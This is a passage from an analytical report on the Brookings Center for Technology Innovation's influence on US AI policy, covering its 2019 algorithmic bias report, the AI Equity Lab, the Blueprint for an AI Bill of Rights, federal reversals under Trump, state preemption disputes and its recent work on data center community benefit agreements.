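Seven of the 11 items are comments or appearances, including all the coverage in the New York Times and on NPR and CNBC, for which CTI supplied reporters with experts. Forbes cited Kevin Desouza's data on state AI regulation, and Government Technology cited a report by Turner Lee and West on community benefit agreements, which are deals between data center developers and the places where they build. Inside AI Policy featured the article by Wheeler and Baer. The Tech Policy Press item is an op-ed by MacCarthy that an editor chose to publish, so it doesn't show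 that a reporter relied on his research.

Coverage in Government Technology and Inside AI Policy may matter more for policy than a quotation in the New York Times, which reaches far more readers but gives them less to act on. The two smaller outlets are written for people who work on these subjects, and a state official looking for a model agreement with a data center developer could use the report directly.

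Data centers are the most common subject among the 11 items, and none is described as being about discrimination by AI systems, the AI Equity Lab's subject. Turner Lee's New York Times interview was about the effects of data centers on rural communities, so she was still discussing who bears the burdens of AI. She and West account for seven of the 11 items, so CTI's press reach depends heavily on two people.

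The list also includes two honors that Turner Lee received in 2026. EBONY magazine named her a STEM Trailblazer on its Power 100 list, and Washingtonian named her one of its Tech Titans. These honors are evidence that she is well known, but not that she has influenced policy.

CSET keeps a similar list, with comments by its researchers in the Wall Street Journal on semiconductors, in TechCrunch on how the government approves the release of advanced models, and on CNBC. These outlets have about the same standing as CTI's. The two centers therefore differ little in press coverage, but they differ greatly in their records of placing people in government.

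Rankings are no better a guide. For more than a decade, James McGann of the University of Pennsylvania published the Global Go To Think Tank Index, which relied on nominations and votes from scholars, journalists, donors and officials. Brookings regularly finished at or near the top. But the voters could not have known the work of thousands of think tanks, so the index largely measured reputation, and Brookings's high rank reflected the whole institution, not CTI. The last edition under McGann came out in January 2021, before the Blueprint, Biden's order and nearly all of the events that CTI's AI policy record depends on.

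## The equity argument in US AI policy, from 2019 to 2026

CTI's main argument about AI is that governments should judge a system first by whether it treats groups of people fairly and by who gains or loses from it. Nicol Turner Lee, Paul Resnick and Genie Barton made this equity argument in May 2019 in *Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation*, the CTI report that OSTP later cited in the Blueprint. Federal policy moved toward their argument under Biden and away from it under Trump.

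### How bias enters a system

Turner Lee and her co-authors call an outcome biased, even if nobody intended harm, when it is systematically worse for members of one group and no relevant difference between the groups justifies it. They concentrate on two causes. The first is past prejudice in the data. Amazon trained a recruiting tool on ten years of résumés, mostly from white men, and the tool marked down any résumé that contained the word "women's". The second is data that covers some groups poorly. When the researcher Joy Buolamwini tested three facial analysis products, they identified white men as male 99% of the time. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was more than 20% in one product and 34% in the other two.

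An algorithm can discriminate even after race and sex are deleted from its data, because other facts can stand in for them. Amazon chose areas for same-day delivery by their number of Prime members and distance to a warehouse, and ended up excluding poor, mostly Black neighborhoods. Deletion can also do harm, as when a risk score ignores sex in the many places where women reoffend less often than men. The score will then overstate the risk that women pose.

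The hardest case in the report is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges use the scores in bail decisions. The news organization ProPublica found that Black defendants were more likely to get a high score than white defendants who were equally likely to reoffend. Northpointe, which sells COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with the same high score reoffended at almost the same rate.

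Both findings can be true. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 100 defendants in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool labels 60 people in the first group high risk, of whom 36 reoffend, and 20 people in the second, of whom 12 reoffend. The label is right 60% of the time in both groups. But the tool wrongly flags 24 of the 50 people in the first group who don't reoffend, or 48%, compared with 8 of 80, or 10%, in the second. An imperfect tool generally can't equalize every kind of error when the groups' underlying rates differ. Those rates are also suspect, since they depend partly on whom the police choose to arrest.

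The report recommends that Congress clarify how civil rights laws that predate the internet apply to automated decisions. It also recommends that Congress allow "sandboxes", where companies try out systems under lighter rules and active supervision, and protect companies that use data on race or sex to look for bias. The report advises companies to complete a "bias impact statement", a set of questions about whom a system affects and how the company will detect errors, and then to audit the system regularly. It advises users to learn how algorithms work and report problems.

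The bias impact statement is voluntary, which makes it weaker than the model it builds on. Turner Lee and her co-authors credit the AI Now Institute with a framework for algorithmic impact assessments that gives affected people notice, a chance to comment and a way to challenge decisions. CTI's version adds questions for the design stage but mostly leaves the company to answer them.

CTI drew on two roundtables with 40 participants, including four from Facebook and one each from CDT and Data & Society. The report discloses that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft gave Brookings general support and that Resnick was a consultant to Facebook. It still criticizes Amazon and Facebook by name, but companies could easily accept its remedy because they would apply it to themselves.

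### The AI Equity Lab

Turner Lee made the argument a standing project in 2023, when CTI launched the AI Equity Lab. She leads the Lab with Renee Cummings, who teaches data science at the University of Virginia. Brookings describes the Lab's aim as inclusive and nondiscriminatory AI in the United States and the Global South. Its work covers criminal justice, education, health care, hiring, housing, financial services, voting and workers' rights. The Lab runs workshops and publishes research. It also planned the "Hidden Figures Repository", a directory of overlooked experts for journalists and officials.

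*Introducing the AI Equity Lab and the path toward more inclusive tech* (2024), the essay that launched the Brookings lab, uses the case of Porcha Woodruff. Detroit police arrested her for robbery and carjacking in February 2023 after facial recognition software matched an old photograph of her. An officer could have noticed without better software that she was eight months pregnant and the suspect was not, so the case supports the Lab's view that designers need advice from people who understand policing.

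By December 2024 the Lab had engaged more than 60 experts on subjects including education, health care, journalism and criminal justice, according to Brookings' *Why an equity lens is critical in the design and deployment*. Kevin Johnstun of the US Education Department joined its panel that month. The Lab's output includes a report on health care, *Health and AI*; three items that Brookings dates between November 2025 and February 2026; and a series called "AI safety and the global majority".

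No known federal rule or law is based on any of this activity. The Lab also started late, and its first full year was the final year of Biden's presidency.

### Ideas or a stage?

Alondra Nelson, OSTP's deputy director for science and society, discussed a "tech equity agenda" with Turner Lee on October 21, 2021, after OSTP had announced its plan for a bill of rights. Nelson explained in Brookings' *Creating a Tech Equity Agenda to Advance American Democracy* (2021) that she and OSTP's director, Eric Lander, had proposed the bill in WIRED, and that a request for public comments on biometrics had opened on October 8. She called Turner Lee's work "so important in this regard", without naming any proposal that OSTP had taken from her. Turner Lee pointed viewers to the request for comments, but Brookings itself did not respond to it.

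The Blueprint came out a year later, and Sorelle Friedler, who led that work at OSTP, presented it at Brookings on December 5, 2022. She said she was "in no way claiming that we are breaking new ground" with the principles, according to Brookings' *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). OSTP hoped to add the weight of the White House and practical guidance to earlier work, much of it by AI Now, Data & Society and civil rights groups.

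One person, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, connects CTI's report to the Blueprint. He took part in the 2019 roundtables and later advised OSTP for 15 months. Hendrix introduces him in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* as someone who helped write the Blueprint. But CTI had invited him as an expert, so ideas may have passed from him to CTI rather than from CTI to him.

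CTI therefore mostly provided a venue, and other organizations did too. The Center for American Progress co-hosted one of OSTP's panels, on AI and health, according to its *RELEASE*. It also pressed Biden in April 2023 to make the Blueprint enforceable through an executive order, according to Axios' *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order* (2023).

The event still had some value because its speakers disagreed. With Friedler present, Harlan Yu of the civil rights group Upturn said he was "extremely troubled" by the Blueprint's apparent exemption for law enforcement and national security. Jerome Greco, a New York public defender, said the exemption mattered because police use facial recognition to pick a suspect and then rely on other evidence at trial, so he has no way to challenge the software in court.

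### What agencies did with the Blueprint

Alex Engler, then at CTI, reviewed the agencies' work a month after the Blueprint appeared. In Brookings' *The AI Bill of Rights makes uneven progress on algorithmic protections*, he found real progress on commercial surveillance, hiring, credit, health care, classroom technology and property valuation, but far too little on the algorithms that affect what students pay for college, on employers' surveillance of workers, and on law enforcement.

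Engler thought this unevenness came from letting agencies choose their own priorities. Agencies will write better rules than a central office could for the problems they care about, but none for the problems they don't. He wanted the White House to coordinate the agencies and press the slow ones. One success he cited was a plan, led by the housing department, to reduce bias in home appraisals. The National Fair Housing Alliance had asked the department to act, which suggests that groups specializing in one field can sometimes influence an agency more directly than a general think tank can.

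Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, looked for effects of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights after a year. They searched the public records of the 15 federal departments for mentions of the Blueprint and for later work that fitted at least one of its five principles. Five departments mentioned it: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. The paper counts twelve departments with work that fitted a principle, but it names only two without, Interior and Transportation, rather than three, so the count may be off by one.

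Most of that work had no traceable link to the Blueprint. The health department published its guide to trustworthy AI in September 2021, before the Blueprint came out. Treasury appointed a responsible AI official in December 2022 to comply with an order from Trump's first term. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 also gave departments a reason to act.

Lage and colleagues conclude that the Blueprint's effect was limited or nonexistent, which is somewhat stronger than their method can support. They relied on public records and interviewed no one, but officials who follow non-binding advice have no duty to say so. They also did not systematically cover independent agencies, and Engler had found some of the best work at three of them, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the EEOC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

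The first year they covered also ended before the White House budget office issued a binding memo in 2024 on how agencies may use AI. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*, trace that memo to the Blueprint. Friedler worked on the Blueprint, so she is not neutral about it, but she was well placed to know. Even if she is right, CTI's only documented part in the Blueprint is one endnote.

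By the end of Biden's term, agencies had also issued housing guidance on tenant screening and a final rule against discrimination by software that supports patient care decisions, according to Legal Newsline's *Justice Department hosts interagency meeting on advancing equity in artificial intelligence*.

### What Trump reversed and what survived

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and in April his budget office replaced the 2024 memo but kept many of its requirements. Friedler and Selbst explain that agencies must still test high-impact systems, assess their effects, consult the public and offer people human review, and that they generally can't use such a system until these protections are in place. Agencies must also keep publishing an inventory of their AI uses. The 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses, including 227 high-impact ones.

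So impact assessments survived a change of party. Turner Lee has proposed a consumer rating for AI, modeled on the Energy Star label for appliances, and promoted it at the 2022 event. That idea is more distinctively hers and would have been easy to trace to her, but it is not among the practices that Friedler and Selbst list from either memo.

The administration stopped requiring agencies to notify people affected by a high-impact system, and it now requires them to reduce only discrimination that is already unlawful. A separate order directed the government to ignore disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory if it falls much harder on one group. That order bears directly on the central concern of the 2019 report, which is largely about harm that no programmer intended. In July 2025 another order, "Preventing Woke AI", aimed to stop agencies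 from buying language models that promote diversity, equity and inclusion in their answers.

The administration said it wanted to remove onerous rules and achieve "global AI dominance". It also wanted a single national policy. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* says Trump's December 2025 order expressed concern that a patchwork of state laws would burden companies, affect interstate commerce and slow innovation.

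Congress had by then refused to override those laws. The Senate voted 99–1 to strip preemption from Trump's main budget bill, and Congress also left it out of the 2026 defense bill, the National Law Review reports. The administration has tried other routes since, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces:

- The December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.
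- In March 2026 the White House published its National Policy Framework, which asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the FTC sought comments on a statement that federal rules preempt laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responds that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the state replaced it before any court decided that question. The replacement, which the governor signed in May 2026, is built around notice, a protection that the federal memo dropped. EPIC said the new law removed many safety and testing requirements, whereas the federal memo kept testing.

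Tom Wheeler and Bill Baer gave CTI's response to the Framework in the article that Inside AI Policy featured. Many others also responded. EPIC had replied on the day of publication, and Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* called the Framework "thin on details". There is no sign that Wheeler and Baer's article changed the Framework or the legislation in Congress.

The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies that use AI. Since most of the discrimination CTI writes about happens when an employer, landlord or police department uses a system, many state equity rules would probably survive. But states could lose the power to require the independent audits of developers that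 Turner Lee has called for.

Trahan's position has moved closer to CTI's. In June she and Obernolte proposed a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By November she wanted a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place. Turner Lee, like many others, had asked the House in 2025 not to strip states of their protections.

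### The case against the equity framing

The argument about innovation is partly about the number of rules. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* defends a single standard on economic grounds and because of competition with China. CTI can point to its sandboxes and to its claim that finding bias early saves companies from lawsuits. Engler also preferred rules for particular uses to the European Union's attempt to regulate many kinds of algorithm at once. These replies address the cost of badly designed rules, but not the cost of 50 different sets. Turner Lee partly agrees with her critics on that point, since she too wants a federal law, but they disagree about how strict it should be.

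The charge of political bias is stronger against the Lab, whose launch essay imagines "AI Freedom Fighters", which sounds like a campaign, than against the 2019 report, which appeals to civil rights statutes from 1964, 1968 and 1974. Critics can also make a serious argument from COMPAS. Turner Lee and her co-authors concede that fairness "is a human, not a mathematical, determination", so a rule that requires fairness has to choose one version of it, and voters may reasonably want another. They also cite research on COMPAS which found that satisfying common notions of fairness could mean releasing more high-risk defendants. They reply that developers should first look for improvements that don't reduce accuracy, such as better data on groups the system serves badly. This is sensible, but it leaves open what to do when those improvements run out.

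CTI is weakest on severe risks, because an argument about hiring software and bail scores is little help with AI that could assist a major cyberattack or escape human control. Engler himself noted that the Blueprint included relatively little about critical infrastructure. People like Woodruff need protection now, but that doesn't justify discounting the larger dangers. AI's progress since Turner Lee's 2025 testimony has made her skepticism about existential threats harder to defend.

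### How the peers frame AI

CSET's security framing has the clearest policy result among the three peers, the chip export restrictions that Ben Buchanan helped design. The framing appeals to both parties, and CSET writes for both. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* treats Trump's Framework as an opening move in a negotiation and identifies child safety as an issue with growing bipartisan support.

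CDT's civil liberties framing and Data & Society's social research have had less demonstrable influence. The best-documented example for each is in the Blueprint, where OSTP drew on CDT's work on test-monitoring software and Data & Society's report on impact assessments. Agencies must now carry out such assessments for high-impact systems. Like CTI's, these citations are in a non-binding document.

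### From algorithms to data centers

CTI's 2026 work focuses less on algorithms and more on data centers. The main product is Turner Lee and West's report *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers*. Cleveland has used such agreements since 2013 for many kinds of project, with stricter terms for those above $20 million. Developers there must set hiring targets, meet goals for employing low-income people and create apprenticeships. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, drew up agreements specifically for data centers when a company planned a 450,000-square-foot facility.

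Turner Lee has also taken up rural issues. In January 2026 she testified at a House small business subcommittee hearing on investment in rural innovation (Turner Lee, 2026). She still asks who gains and who loses, but the losers she has in mind now include towns that face a new data center as well as people whom software misjudges.

CTI has changed its emphasis less on existential risk. The Lab's series on AI safety brings in experts from outside the West to challenge what it regards as Western-centric assumptions. This widens the debate, but it is a different task from working out whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one.

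The work on data centers suits a period when the federal government is hostile to the equity argument, because a city can sign an agreement without waiting for Congress. Its influence could also be easier to trace, since any terms a city copied from Turner Lee and West would appear in the contract. Signing such an agreement would not be enough to show their influence, because Cleveland was already using such agreements 13 years before their report.
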